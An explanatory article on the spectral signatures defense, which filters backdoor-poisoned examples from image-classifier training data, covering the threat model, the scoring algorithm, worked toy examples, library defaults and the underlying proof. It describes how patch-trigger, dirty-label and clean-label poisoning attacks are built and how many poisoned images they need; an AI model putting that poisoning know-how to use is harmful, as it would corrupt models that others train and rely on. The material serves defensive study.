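# The spectral signatures defense against backdoor-poisoned training data

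## What problem does the spectral signatures defense address?

The spectral signatures defense is a method for finding and removing training examples that an attacker planted to give a neural network a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the network misclassify any input containing a pattern the attacker chose. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proposed it for image classifiers in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, scores every training example using the network's internal activations, removes the highest scorers in each class and trains again from scratch. The name refers to the spectrum of a matrix, which is the set of its eigenvalues. The method relies on a trace that planted examples leave in the spectrum of the activations' covariance matrix.

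### A grey pixel on a plane

Tran and colleagues ran their experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small colour photographs with ten classes, such as airplane and bird, and 5,000 training images per class. In one of their examples, the attacker takes pictures of planes, turns a single pixel near the bottom right grey, labels the pictures "bird" and adds them to the training set. A person might mistake the pixel for a bit of cloud. A network trained on this data still learns what birds and planes look like, because it sees thousands of correctly labelled examples of both. But it also learns to associate a grey pixel in that spot with the label "bird", since nothing else in the planted pictures accounts for the label. The attacker can then add the pixel to a new photograph of a plane and expect the network to classify it as a bird.

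This is a *backdoor attack*, in which the attacker plants training examples so that the model behaves normally until an input carries a chosen pattern, the *trigger*. The model then gives that input the label the attacker wants, the *target class*, which here is "bird". A *patch trigger* is a small fixed mark, such as the single pixel, X and L used in the 2018 experiments. The doctored planes are *poisoned examples*, and all other training examples are *clean*.

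Such attacks are usually measured by their *attack success rate*, the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's label. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) counts only test images from outside the target class, which makes sense because a bird with a grey pixel that is classified as "bird" is not evidence of a backdoor. In one plane-to-bird run with 500 poisoned images, the network of Tran and colleagues classified 89.8% of triggered planes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data. For several other triggers, 250 poisoned images were enough, but with the grey pixel, 250 images did not reach the success rate of roughly 90% that Tran and colleagues required before they considered a backdoor installed.

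Ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor, because a defender measures accuracy on held-out images, which do not carry the trigger. The network from the 500-plane attack classified 92.3% of the CIFAR-10 test set correctly, against 92.7% for one with clean training data, and networks in the same experiments differed by more than that from run to run. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for both a clean network and one with a patch backdoor, at a poisoning rate of 0.3% and an attack success rate of 100%.

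Some attacks do reduce accuracy. In tests by Tajalli and colleagues, WaNet, which warps the whole image slightly instead of stamping a mark on it, lowered a network's accuracy from 73.3% to 66.8% on CIFAR-100, a similar image dataset with a hundred classes. But to notice the drop, a defender would have to know to expect 73.3%, and learning that requires training on clean data, which the defender lacks.

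### Wrong labels and right ones

The grey-pixel attack is easy to spot because it is a *dirty-label attack*, one whose poisoned examples carry a wrong label. Anyone looking through the images labelled "bird" would find hundreds of planes. Even a crude filter helps. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean, ran it on a training set of 50,000 images that included 100 poisoned ones, and inspected the images whose labels the classifier rated least likely. The first 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average. This gives a human inspector a good lead, but about 80 poisoned images remain to be found.

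The poisoned examples in a *clean-label attack* look correctly labelled, so checking for wrong labels won't find them. The simplest version, which adds the trigger to real birds and keeps their labels, mostly fails. When Turner and colleagues tried it at 25% poisoning, only one class went above a 50% success rate. The network can already recognise the birds without the trigger, so the trigger adds no useful information. Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before applying the trigger, either by shifting each picture part of the way towards another class with a generative model or by adding an adversarial perturbation (a small change to the pixels, computed to mislead a classifier). To a human, the result still looks like a correctly labelled bird, but the trigger is now the easiest feature for the network to learn. The original spectral signatures experiments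 all used dirty-label attacks, so their results can't be assumed to hold for clean-label ones.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

Tran and colleagues adopted a threat model, a set of assumptions about the attacker and the user, in which the attacker has access to the training data and knows the network's architecture and training algorithm. The user trains the network on data from an outside source, so the attacker can influence it only through what goes into that data. The attacker wants the network to classify inputs containing the trigger as the target class without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

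The assumption that outsiders can tamper with training data has, if anything, become more plausible. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TraceGuard* that developers of models for images and text assemble their training sets from web crawls, public datasets and third-party sources, and that nobody can verify the integrity of every source.

The defender has the full labeled training set and can look inside the trained network, but doesn't know the trigger or the target class and has no trusted clean data like that used for the 1,024-image filter. The method therefore has to check every class, since any of them might be the target, and compare the examples in each class with one another, since there are no trusted clean examples. The 2018 procedure does need one piece of outside knowledge, an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, which a real defender would have to guess.

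Some backdoors fall outside this threat model. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys attacks that tamper directly with the weights of a trained network, such as one that others download and build on. These attacks may leave nothing in the training data for a filter to find.

Backdoor attacks on neural networks are about a year older than the defense. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered an attacker who trains a network and gives it to an unsuspecting user. A single bright pixel was enough to control their digit recogniser, and their traffic-sign detector read a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence. They warned that validation tests alone would not catch the attack. Later that year, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*,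 Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed that the attacker does not need to control the training. They added about 50 poisoned photographs to some 600,000 and attacked face recognition with a success rate above 90%, without knowing the model or the other training data. When Tran and colleagues presented their defense in 2018 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, they reported that no effective defense existed. Theirs has since become a standard baseline. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) chose the 2018 version over stronger known variants because it is widely used as a reference defense. Others use it as a component. In *SCRUB-FL*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) apply spectral analysis to federated learning, where many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant runs the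 analysis to find suspicious examples in its own data.

### How much of the data is poisoned

Researchers who report that "10%" of the data was poisoned do not all divide by the same total. Three measures are in use.

The *dataset poison rate*, p, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of all training examples. The *poison ratio* is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean examples in the target class. Tran and colleagues report this ratio as a percentage in their results. *Contamination*, ε, is the poisoned share of all examples that carry the target label after the attack. The table shows all three measures for 500 plane images added to CIFAR-10's bird class and for the heaviest attack in Tamang. In that attack, the attacker relabels 5,000 images from other classes in place, so the size of the dataset does not change.

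| Measure | 500 poisoned images added | 5,000 images relabelled (Tamang) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset poison rate (p) | 500 / 50,500 ≈ 1% | 5,000 / 50,000 = 10% |
| Poison ratio | 500 / 5,000 = 10% | 5,000 / 5,000 = 100% |
| Contamination (ε) | 500 / 5,500 ≈ 9.1% | 5,000 / 10,000 = 50% |

The 2018 paper and Tamang both label their attacks "10%", but the amounts of poison differ. About one in eleven images labelled "bird" is a plane in the 2018 attack, while half of the target class is poison in Tamang's. Tamang's 1% setting matches the 2018 paper's 10%.

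Tamang gives a formula for converting between the measures. If the poison rate is p and clean examples of the target class make up a share q of the dataset, contamination is p / (q + p). With ten equal classes, q is 0.10. The number of classes multiplies the effect of a given poison rate, because when a dataset is split into more classes, each class is smaller and a fixed number of poisoned examples fills more of it. For a poison ratio r, contamination is r / (1 + r), which is close to r when r is small. Contamination is the most relevant measure for the defense, which examines one class at a time. The original paper uses ε for a percentage of added images in its results, a share of the mixture in its theory, and a count of images in its algorithm.

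### Features and the direction of greatest spread

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The *features* of an example are the vector of activations that one chosen layer of the trained network produces for it. These vectors are long, with 8,192 numbers per image even in Tamang's fairly small network.

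Suppose each image were represented by only two numbers. Every image labeled "bird" would then be a dot on a sheet of paper, and the class would be a cloud of dots. The *mean* is the cloud's balance point. Subtracting it from every dot centers the cloud at zero and gives the *centered* features. The *covariance* is a small table of numbers that records how widely the dots spread along each axis and whether the two coordinates tend to rise and fall together. This table is enough to calculate the spread along any line through the mean.

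We can lay a ruler across the mean, turn it, and at each angle drop every dot perpendicularly onto it. We then square each dot's distance from the mean along the ruler and add up the squares. The *top singular vector* is the ruler's direction when this sum is largest. If r₁, …, rₙ are the feature vectors of a class and μ is their mean, it is the vector v of length one that maximises the sum of ((rᵢ − μ) · v)² over all i. It is also the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The definition is the same with 8,192 coordinates as with two.

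A single poisoned example can pull this direction towards itself. Suppose ten birds lie within one unit of a central point, evenly balanced around it, and one poisoned plane lies eleven units to the east. The plane moves the mean of all eleven dots one unit east, so it lies ten units from the mean. It therefore contributes 100 to the sum of squared distances from the mean along the east–west line, while all ten birds together contribute at most 10 along the north–south line. The direction of greatest spread therefore runs almost exactly east–west, towards the plane. A defender who measured distances along it would find one dot far out at the end and ten close to the middle. One in eleven examples is poisoned here, the same proportion as 500 planes among 5,000 birds.

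The example assumes that the plane lies far from the birds, but it would not if the coordinates were raw pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and bird photographs differ from one another in nearly all of them, so one grey pixel barely moves the dot. Tran and colleagues tried their method directly on the images and found the signal too weak to detect. In the later layers of a backdoored network, the pixel must have a much larger effect, because it changes the network's answer from "plane" to "bird". The defender can therefore find the poisoned examples only after a network has learned the backdoor, by examining that network's features.

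## How are examples scored and removed, and the model retrained?

Tran and colleagues present the defense as a short algorithm with three inputs: the training set, an untrained network with one layer chosen to supply the features, and ε, an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples. In their experiments, the chosen layer is near the end of the network.

1. Train the network on all the data, including whatever poison it contains.
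2. Take the examples that carry one particular label, run each through the trained network and collect the features r₁, …, rₙ.
3. Average the features to get the class mean μ, subtract μ from each vector, and stack the results into a matrix M with one row per example and one column per feature.
4. Compute v, the top right singular vector of M.
5. Give each example the *outlier score* τᵢ = ((rᵢ − μ) · v)².
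6. Remove the 1.5ε examples with the highest scores.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other label and pool the examples that remain.
8. Reset the network to random weights and train it on the pooled data. The defender keeps this second network.

The vector v in step 4 is a right singular vector of M, so it has one entry per feature and is a direction in feature space. The left singular vectors have one entry per example. An example's score is the square of its distance from the class mean along v, so an example very far from the mean still scores zero if its offset from the mean is perpendicular to v.

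Subtracting the mean in step 3 is essential. In one of the 2018 experiments, the mean feature vector of the clean bird images had a length of about 79, which is large compared with the spread of the individual vectors around it. Without the subtraction, the sum of squares would be largest roughly along the line from zero to that mean, and the score would mostly measure what all the bird images have in common.

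The defender computes v once per class, from data that still contains the poison, and removes all the budgeted examples at once. The factor of 1.5 leaves a margin for error, so the defender can still remove the poisoned examples if some clean ones score higher.

### A class of ten points

Suppose each example in a class has two features. Eight examples are clean, two at each of the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and two are poisoned, both at (6, 0). The clean examples have a mean of (0, 0), but the poisoned ones shift the class mean to (1.2, 0).

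After centering, the squared distances add up to 61.6 along the horizontal axis and 4 along the vertical axis. The two coordinates are uncorrelated, so the points vary most along the horizontal axis, and v is (1, 0). Each point's score is the square of its centered horizontal coordinate.

| Point | Examples | After centering | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0) | 2 poisoned | (4.8, 0) | 23.04 |
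| (−1, 0) | 2 clean | (−2.2, 0) | 4.84 |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | 4 clean | (−1.2, 1) and (−1.2, −1) | 1.44 |
| (1, 0) | 2 clean | (−0.2, 0) | 0.04 |

If a defender knows that at most two examples are poisoned, the filter removes the 1.5 × 2 = 3 examples with the highest scores. These are both poisoned examples and one of the two clean examples at (−1, 0).

The clean example that is removed lies on the opposite side of the class from the poison. The clean points nearest to the poison, at (1, 0), are the least likely to be removed, because the poison has shifted the mean almost to their position. Examples therefore score high when they are far from the mean in either direction along v, and some of them may look nothing like the poisoned ones.

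### Why the score is a square

If v is a top singular vector, so is −v. Numerical software may return either one, and the sign doesn't indicate which end of the line the poison is at. Suppose a defender skipped the squaring and removed the three examples in the toy class with the largest projections. This would succeed with v = (1, 0), where the poisoned points project to 4.8. But with v = (−1, 0), the same points project to −4.8, at the bottom of the ranking, so the defender would remove both examples at (−1, 0) and one at (0, 1) or (0, −1), and keep all the poison.

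Scoring by the absolute value of the projection instead of its square would remove the same examples, because squaring does not change the order of non-negative numbers. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) use the absolute value in *SPECTRE* when they describe the 2018 method, which they call the "PCA defense" after principal component analysis, the standard name for finding directions of greatest spread.

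### Why each class is scored on its own

A trained classifier tells classes apart by placing them far apart in its later layers. If the defender pooled all ten classes of CIFAR-10 before looking for the direction of greatest spread, that direction would most likely separate some kinds of object from others, such as vehicles from animals. A few hundred planes labelled "bird" would barely affect it. Among only the images labelled "bird", the differences between classes are largely gone, so the planes with the trigger stand out from the rest.

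Removal also has to happen within each class, because scores from different classes are on different scales. Suppose the toy dataset has a second class with no poison, whose points are (5, 0), (−5, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its mean is zero, its v is again the horizontal axis, and its two outer points each score 25. A single ranking across both classes would place these two clean examples above the poisoned ones, which score 23.04. Tamang deals with this by replacing each raw score with its percentile rank within its class, so a value of 0.95 means the example scores higher than about 95% of its class, however spread out that class is.

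### Why the second network starts from random weights

After step 7, the first network still classifies a plane with a grey pixel as a bird, because removing examples from the dataset does not change what the network has already learned from them. Continuing to train it on the filtered data might not remove the backdoor. If the filter has worked, hardly any of the remaining images contain the trigger, so the network could fit them perfectly and still use the rule that a grey pixel means "bird".

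Some defenses do take this route, which takes less computation. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) covers fine-tuning, which trains the backdoored network further on a small set of clean examples to try to weaken the backdoor. Fine-tuning requires trusted clean data, which the defender here lacks.

Retraining from scratch also means that the filter doesn't have to be perfect. Any poisoned examples that survive must install the backdoor in a new network, and a small number often can't. When Hayase and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 with a single-pixel trigger, the attack became ineffective once the number of poisoned images fell to around 64. A filter that reduced 500 poisoned images to a few dozen could therefore be enough against that trigger, provided the second network didn't start from weights trained on the removed images. Other triggers may need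 fewer examples to work.

### How much clean data the filter removes

Step 6 removes the same number of examples from every class, so a class with no poison loses only clean examples. If the toy class had only its eight clean points, a budget of three would still remove three of them.

On CIFAR-10, a poison ratio of 10% means 500 poisoned images, so the filter removes 750 images per class, or 7,500 in total. At most 500 of these are poisoned, so at least 7,000 are clean, which is 14% of all the clean training data. With a perfect ranking, the filter removes 250 clean images from the target class and 750 from each of the other nine. For each poisoned image it misses, it removes one more clean image. Halving the poison ratio to 5% halves all of these numbers.

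The clean images that go are not a random sample, either. They are the ones furthest out along their class's main direction of variation.

Losing clean images seems not to have harmed the networks in the 2018 experiments. After Tran and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained their residual networks, the networks classified between 92.2% and 93.0% of clean test images correctly, compared with 92.7% for a network trained only on clean data. Their results tables show how many poisoned images remained after filtering, but not how many clean ones were removed. If the runs followed the algorithm as printed, CIFAR-10 classifiers can lose a seventh of their clean training data with little or no drop in accuracy.

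The algorithm's removal budget is the same number of examples for every class, which may not work for datasets with classes of unequal size. A budget of 750, for example, would remove all of any class with fewer than 750 examples. A defender would do better to remove a fixed share of each class.

Another way to keep more clean data is to identify the target class and filter only that one. Hayase and colleagues do this in SPECTRE, a later defense that rescales the features before scoring them. They still remove 1.5 times the number of poisoned examples, but only from a single class, so an attack with 500 poisoned images leads to 750 removals instead of 7,500. When they applied the 2018 scoring rule to a single-pixel attack of this size, it caught 94% of the poisoned images, which implies that only about 280 of the 750 removed images were clean. Filtering the wrong class would leave all the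 poison in place. Their method for selecting the class, which uses a more elaborate score than the 2018 one, chose correctly for every attack they tested with a success rate above 33%.

### What the software does by default

Two widely used libraries include the defense, but neither applies the budget exactly as the algorithm does. Both take a share of the data as input instead of a count.

The documentation for the *art.defences.detector.poison* module of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a Python library of attacks and defenses, lists two settings that determine how many examples are flagged. They are the expected share of poison, with a default of 0.33, and a multiplier, with the usual default of 1.5. Multiplying the two defaults and applying the result to each class, as the 2018 rule suggests, would flag 49.5% of the training data, or 2,475 of the 5,000 images in each class of clean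 CIFAR-10. A user who suspects a lighter attack would need to lower the expected share before running the tool. The module returns the scores of the suspected examples and a list that marks each training example as clean or poisoned, but leaves removal and retraining to the user.

BackdoorBench is a library for comparing attacks and defenses under the same conditions. Its documentation for *defense.spectral* describes the full procedure, including retraining. By default, the defense treats every label as a possible target. Wu and colleagues set the removal budget at the 85th percentile, so the filter removes the top 15% of a class. This is 1.5 times the 10% poisoning rate of the heavier attacks in the 2018 paper.

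Wu and colleagues kept such settings fixed across about 8,000 pairings of attack and defense. They argue that tuning each method to each attack would mislead, because a real defender has no rule for choosing the values and a method's sensitivity to its settings is part of its performance. This policy is reasonable for a benchmark, but it can make too small a removal budget look like a failure of the scoring. In Tamang's heaviest attack, where 5,000 of the target class's 10,000 images are poisoned, a cut at the 85th percentile removes only 1,500 images from that class. At least 3,500 poisoned images would remain, even if they all scored higher than every clean image.

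A second version, BackdoorBench's *detection_pretrain.spectral*, avoids part of this confusion by stopping before the retraining. It reports the share of poisoned examples the filter flagged and the share of clean examples it flagged by mistake. Users can also choose the layer.

| Implementation | Default budget | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues, algorithm | 1.5ε examples per class; the user supplies ε | A retrained network |
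| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | Expected share 0.33, multiplier 1.5 | Scores and a clean-or-poisoned flag for each example |
| BackdoorBench, full defense | Top 15% | A retrained network and its test results |
| Tamang, aegis-scan | Top 10% of each class counts as suspicious | Ranks and a written report |

The last entry is an open-source command-line tool that combines the spectral score with a second detector that splits each class into two clusters. The tool uses the 10% cutoff only to check whether the two detectors agree about an example.

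### Computing costs

A NeurIPS reviewer of Tran and colleagues' paper was concerned only about how much computation the singular value decomposition needs and whether the method could be applied to large real-world problems. The decomposition takes less computation than the rest of the method.

Wu and colleagues give the defense's computation as the cube of the number of features, plus a full training run, which in their CIFAR-10 experiments means 100 passes through the data. With the 4,096 features per image that Hayase and colleagues used, one decomposition takes about 70 billion operations, and decompositions for all ten classes take 700 billion. Removing 7,500 images leaves 43,000, so the network processes 4.3 million images in 100 passes. Even at ten million operations per image, which is low for a residual network, retraining takes 43 trillion operations, about sixty times as many as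 the decompositions.

The cubic figure also overstates the computation needed, because a full decomposition of a class's matrix produces thousands of singular vectors and the score uses only one. To find it, the defender can start with a random vector, multiply it by M and then by the transpose of M, rescale the result to length one, and repeat. The vector turns towards v with each round, and turns faster when the greatest spread clearly exceeds the second greatest. For a class of 5,000 images with 8,192 features each, one round takes about 82 million multiplications. Each image belongs to only one class, so the number of multiplications in a round over the whole dataset grows in proportion to the number of images, however many classes there are.

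Tamang found that the default decomposition routine in NumPy, Python's standard numerical library, reliably ran out of memory on matrices of this size, even though the computer had plenty free. The matrix would occupy only about 330 megabytes in double precision. Switching to a different routine from the related library SciPy solved the problem.

In the CIFAR-10 example, retraining takes about 85% as much computation as the first training run because it uses 43,000 of the original 50,500 images, so the defense nearly doubles the total computation for training. Fine-tuning with the settings of Wu and colleagues uses 5% of the training data for the same number of passes, so it takes about one-twentieth of the computation needed to retrain on the full set. For a network that takes weeks to train, a defender who could obtain a few thousand trustworthy examples would have a strong reason to try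 fine-tuning first.

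## Why should poisoned examples stand out along the top singular vector?

In the toy class of ten points, the poisoned examples stood out because they sat at (6, 0), far from everything else. In a real attack, training determines where they end up. Tran and colleagues justify their defense with a theorem and a hypothesis. The theorem, which has a short proof, is that most poisoned examples in a class score higher than most clean ones if the averages of the two groups are far enough apart, compared with how much the examples in each group vary. The hypothesis is that training on backdoored data pushes the averages that far apart, and the evidence for it is mainly experimental.

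### A class as a mixture of two groups

Suppose the features of the examples with the target label come from two distributions. With probability 1 − ε, an example comes from D, the distribution of clean features, and with probability ε it comes from W, the distribution of poisoned ones. The whole class then follows the mixture

F = (1 − ε)D + εW,

where ε is the contamination. Let μ_D and μ_W be the means of the two groups, Σ_D and Σ_W their covariance matrices, and Δ = μ_D − μ_W the difference between the means. The mean of the whole class, μ_F, lies on the line between μ_D and μ_W, at a distance of ε‖Δ‖ from the clean mean and (1 − ε)‖Δ‖ from the poisoned one.

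The covariance of F measures spread around μ_F, not around each group's own mean, so each group contributes an extra term. For the clean group, the spread around μ_F is Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ, and for the poisoned group it is Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ. Weighting the groups by 1 − ε and ε and adding them gives

Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The first term comes from differences among the clean birds, the second from differences among the poisoned planes, and the last from the gap between the two means. Along a unit vector u, the last term adds variance ε(1 − ε)⟨u, Δ⟩², where ⟨u, Δ⟩ is the dot product. This is zero if u is perpendicular to Δ and reaches its maximum, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², if u points along Δ.

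In the toy class, ε is 0.2 and the clean points have a variance of 0.5 along each axis. The two poisoned points coincide, and the clean and poisoned means are 6 apart horizontally. The horizontal variance is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 36 = 6.16, and the vertical variance is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying both by 10, the number of points, gives 61.6 and 4, the same sums of squares as before.

The idea comes from robust statistics, which studies how to estimate quantities such as a mean when some of the data is corrupt. A small group of corrupt points can't move the mean far without adding a lot of variance in the same direction. Suppose a fraction ε of the examples is poisoned, and Δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean means. The poison then moves the overall mean by a distance s = ε‖Δ‖ and adds s²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance along Δ. With one poisoned example in eleven, the added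 variance is 10s².

### What separation means

Let v be the top eigenvector of Σ_F. Tran and colleagues call D and W *ε-spectrally separable* if there is a threshold t > 0 such that

- less than a share ε of the clean examples have |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| > t, and
- less than a share ε of the poisoned examples have |⟨X − μ_F, v⟩| < t.

The outlier score is the square of this projection, so the definition requires most clean examples to score below t² and most poisoned ones above it.

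Tran and colleagues write that removing the top ε share of the points would then essentially guarantee the removal of all the poison, but their definition does not guarantee this. With 5,000 clean birds and 500 poisoned planes, ε is 1/11, so up to 454 birds could lie above the threshold. If those birds had the highest scores, removing the top 500 images would remove only 46 planes. Removing 750 images, as the algorithm does, would remove 296 planes and leave 204. A defender might have to discard nearly 2ε of the class to remove everything above the threshold, and up to 45 planes below it could still remain.

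### How far apart the means must be

Lemma 3.1 in the 2018 paper gives a simple condition for separability. Suppose ε is below 1/2 and both groups have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, which in matrix notation is Σ_D, Σ_W ⪯ σ²I. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then D and W are ε-spectrally separable.

Taking square roots shows that the means must lie at least √(6/ε) × σ apart, which is about 7.7σ at 10% contamination, 11σ at 5% and 24.5σ at 1%. Rarer poison must lie further out because fewer examples contribute to the last term of Σ_F.

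σ is the largest standard deviation of either group in any direction, so a varied class has a larger σ. The definition allows a clean class to have subpopulations, such as bears and cats within a class of mammals, although one NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Tran and colleagues understood it to assume there are none. If the subpopulations lie far apart, they raise σ, and the poison must then lie further from the clean mean to meet the condition.

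### Why v points towards the poison

The proof starts by showing that v has a large component along Δ. Since v is the direction of greatest variance, the variance along v is at least as large as the variance along Δ, which is at least ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The spread within the two groups contributes at most σ² to the variance along v, and the gap between the means contributes ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩². Therefore

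ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≤ σ² + ε(1 − ε)⟨v, Δ⟩²,

which rearranges to

⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε)).

The condition in Lemma 3.1 means that σ² is at most ε‖Δ‖²/6. Substituting this shows that ⟨v, Δ⟩² is at least (1 − 1/(6(1 − ε)))‖Δ‖². For ε below 1/2, that is at least two thirds of ‖Δ‖², and so at least 4σ²/ε. Tran and colleagues call this step Lemma 3.3. The projections of the two means onto v are therefore at least 2σ/√ε apart.

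### Why the scores then separate

The rest of the proof, Lemma 3.2, uses Chebyshev's inequality: at most a fraction 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean. With k = 1/√ε, at most a fraction ε of the clean examples lie more than σ/√ε from the clean mean along v.

Let g = |⟨v, Δ⟩| be the distance between the projected means. The clean mean is εg from μ_F along v, so if we set the threshold at

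t = εg + σ/√ε,

at most a share ε of the clean examples lie beyond it. The poisoned mean is (1 − ε)g from μ_F. For a poisoned example to fall below the threshold, it must therefore lie more than

(1 − ε)g − t = (1 − 2ε)g − σ/√ε

from its own mean. When ε is small, 1 − 2ε is close to 1. Since g is at least 2σ/√ε, this distance is then roughly σ/√ε or more, and Chebyshev's inequality limits the share of such examples to about ε.

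At 1% contamination, for instance, σ/√ε is 10σ. Along v, at least 99% of each group lies within 10σ of its own mean, and the means are more than 20σ apart, so a threshold can separate these portions of the two groups.

### Two slips in the printed proof

The printed proof contains two slips, found by reworking the algebra, but neither affects the main idea. Lemma 3.3 states only that ⟨v, Δ⟩² ≥ 2σ²/ε, but its proof gives 4σ²/ε, which the rest of the argument needs. With the smaller value, the projected means could be only 1.41σ/√ε apart, and Chebyshev's inequality would allow up to 5.8ε of the poison to fall below the threshold.

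The printed proof of Lemma 3.2 also omits the factor 1 − 2ε in front of g. The omission is harmless at low contamination because the bound on g has some slack. With the constant 6, the corrected argument holds up to about 5% contamination. At 10%, it requires a constant of about 7.4, which raises the required distance from 7.7σ to 8.6σ. The constant grows without limit as contamination approaches 50%, where μ_F lies midway between the two means and clean examples score as high as poisoned ones.

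Tran and colleagues describe their constants as somewhat arbitrary and did not try to optimise them. The scaling matters more than the constants. At low contamination, the required distance is proportional to σ/√ε.

### How far apart the features were in the experiments

Tran and colleagues report measurements that let us test the condition for two attacks. In one, images of planes with an added grey pixel were labelled "bird", and in the other, images of cars with an added brown pixel were labelled "cat". For each target class, they report how far the poison moved the mean, along with the largest singular values with and without the poison.

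They do not give the number of poisoned images, but 500 fits the measurements. 250 does not, because the shift in the mean would then imply more variance along Δ than they measured in any direction. They describe the singular values once as those of the centered feature matrix and once as those of its covariance matrix. The table assumes the first, so the variance is the squared singular value divided by the number of images. The last four rows are calculated from the measurements above them.

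| | Planes labelled "bird" | Cars labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean, ε‖Δ‖ | 6.19 | 7.34 |
| Top singular value, without and with poison | 1,194 and 1,613 | 1,017 and 1,884 |
| Second singular value, without and with poison | 1,116 and 1,207 | 892 and 1,031 |
| Distance between the means, ‖Δ‖ | 68 | 81 |
| Largest clean standard deviation, σ | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Distance in units of σ | 4.0 | 5.6 |
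| ε‖Δ‖²/σ² (Lemma 3.1 requires 6) | 1.5 | 2.9 |

The ratios for both attacks are well below the required 6. On the other reading of the singular values, they would be about 0.35 and 0.58. They would also be lower if the poisoned images varied more than the clean ones, since σ must cover both groups. Yet in what appear to be the same two attacks, the filter missed only 7 of the 500 planes and none of the cars. The condition in Lemma 3.1 is therefore sufficient for the defense to work, but not necessary.

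The proof's claim about the direction of v holds up better than its claim about the scores. The inequality for ⟨v, Δ⟩² guarantees that v has some component along Δ whenever the ratio in the last row exceeds 1/(1 − ε), which is 1.1 at this contamination level. The ratio exceeds that threshold for both attacks. If the poisoned images vary no more than the clean ones, the measured top singular values imply that the cosine between v and Δ is at least 0.70 for the planes and 0.90 for the cars. With 4,096 features, a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.016 with Δ.

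Chebyshev's inequality is the looser part of the argument because it has to hold for every distribution, including heavy-tailed ones. Suppose each group follows a normal distribution along v with standard deviation σ, and the means are 4σ apart. With a threshold of 2σ, about 6% of the clean examples would be above the threshold and 5% of the poisoned ones below it. Both figures are under the 9.1% that the definition allows.

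With the planes included, the second singular value of the bird class is 1,207, close to the top value of 1,194 without them. The corresponding values for the cat class are also close, at 1,031 and 1,017. The simplest explanation is that the poison adds a new top direction and pushes the class's own main direction into second place.

If the ratio falls below 1, the method can fail completely. Suppose the clean birds vary most along a direction perpendicular to Δ, and their variance there exceeds what the gap between the means adds along Δ. Then v can point in that direction instead of along Δ. If the poisoned planes vary by the same amount in that direction, their scores look just like those of the birds, even if the two groups don't overlap along Δ.

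### From distributions to a finite dataset

Lemma 3.1 is about distributions, whereas a defender has a finite set of examples. Tran and colleagues therefore add a version for samples, Corollary A.2, which requires ε < 1/4, the larger separation ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε, and that no example is extremely far from its group's mean compared with the typical distance. If there are d features and the number of examples n is at least on the order of d log n / ε, the sample is separable with probability at least 9/10. The bound is divided by ε because there must be enough poisoned examples alone to estimate their own covariance well.

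A CIFAR-10 class is much too small to meet this sample-size requirement. With d = 4,096 features, n = 5,500 images and a poisoned fraction ε of one in eleven, d log n / ε is about 390,000, ignoring the unspecified constant in front.

However, Lemma 3.1 can be applied directly to a dataset of any size, because it holds for any pair of distributions with finite covariance. We can let D be the clean examples in the dataset and W the poisoned ones, with equal weight on each example within D and within W, provided that σ describes the spread of those same examples. A large sample is needed only to infer their spread from that of a wider population. The ratios in the table don't depend on this inference because they use the variance of the actual clean images.

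### Why training might amplify the trigger

The lemmas assume that Δ is large, but the theory does not establish why it should be. Tran and colleagues propose that training amplifies the trigger. Because the grey pixel is the only reliable clue to a poisoned plane's label, a network can reduce its training error by turning a tiny difference in the image into a large difference in the features, which separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones. They present this as an intuition and, in their conclusion, as an assumption.

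The main evidence is that the method fails on raw pixels but works on the features of a trained network. Tran and colleagues also tried simpler scores on the same features. The lengths of the feature vectors partly separated the two groups, with substantial overlap, and projections onto a random direction did not separate them adequately. The mixture model explains both results. A vector's length combines variation in thousands of directions, most of them unrelated to the poison, and a random direction is almost perpendicular to Δ.

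But these experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from the trigger. All the poisoned images came from another class, and a plane differs from a bird even without the grey pixel. If the later layers still represent some of the plane's features, Δ would be large even without any amplification. Training a network on mislabelled planes without the pixel would help measure this effect, but Tran and colleagues do not report such a test.

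Another NeurIPS reviewer considered the amplification in higher layers perhaps the paper's most interesting result and attributed it to the network's large number of parameters. The reviewer asked whether the separation would remain with a different number of filters or after distilling the network into a much smaller one. The published paper adds results for a second architecture, VGG, but does not systematically vary network size.

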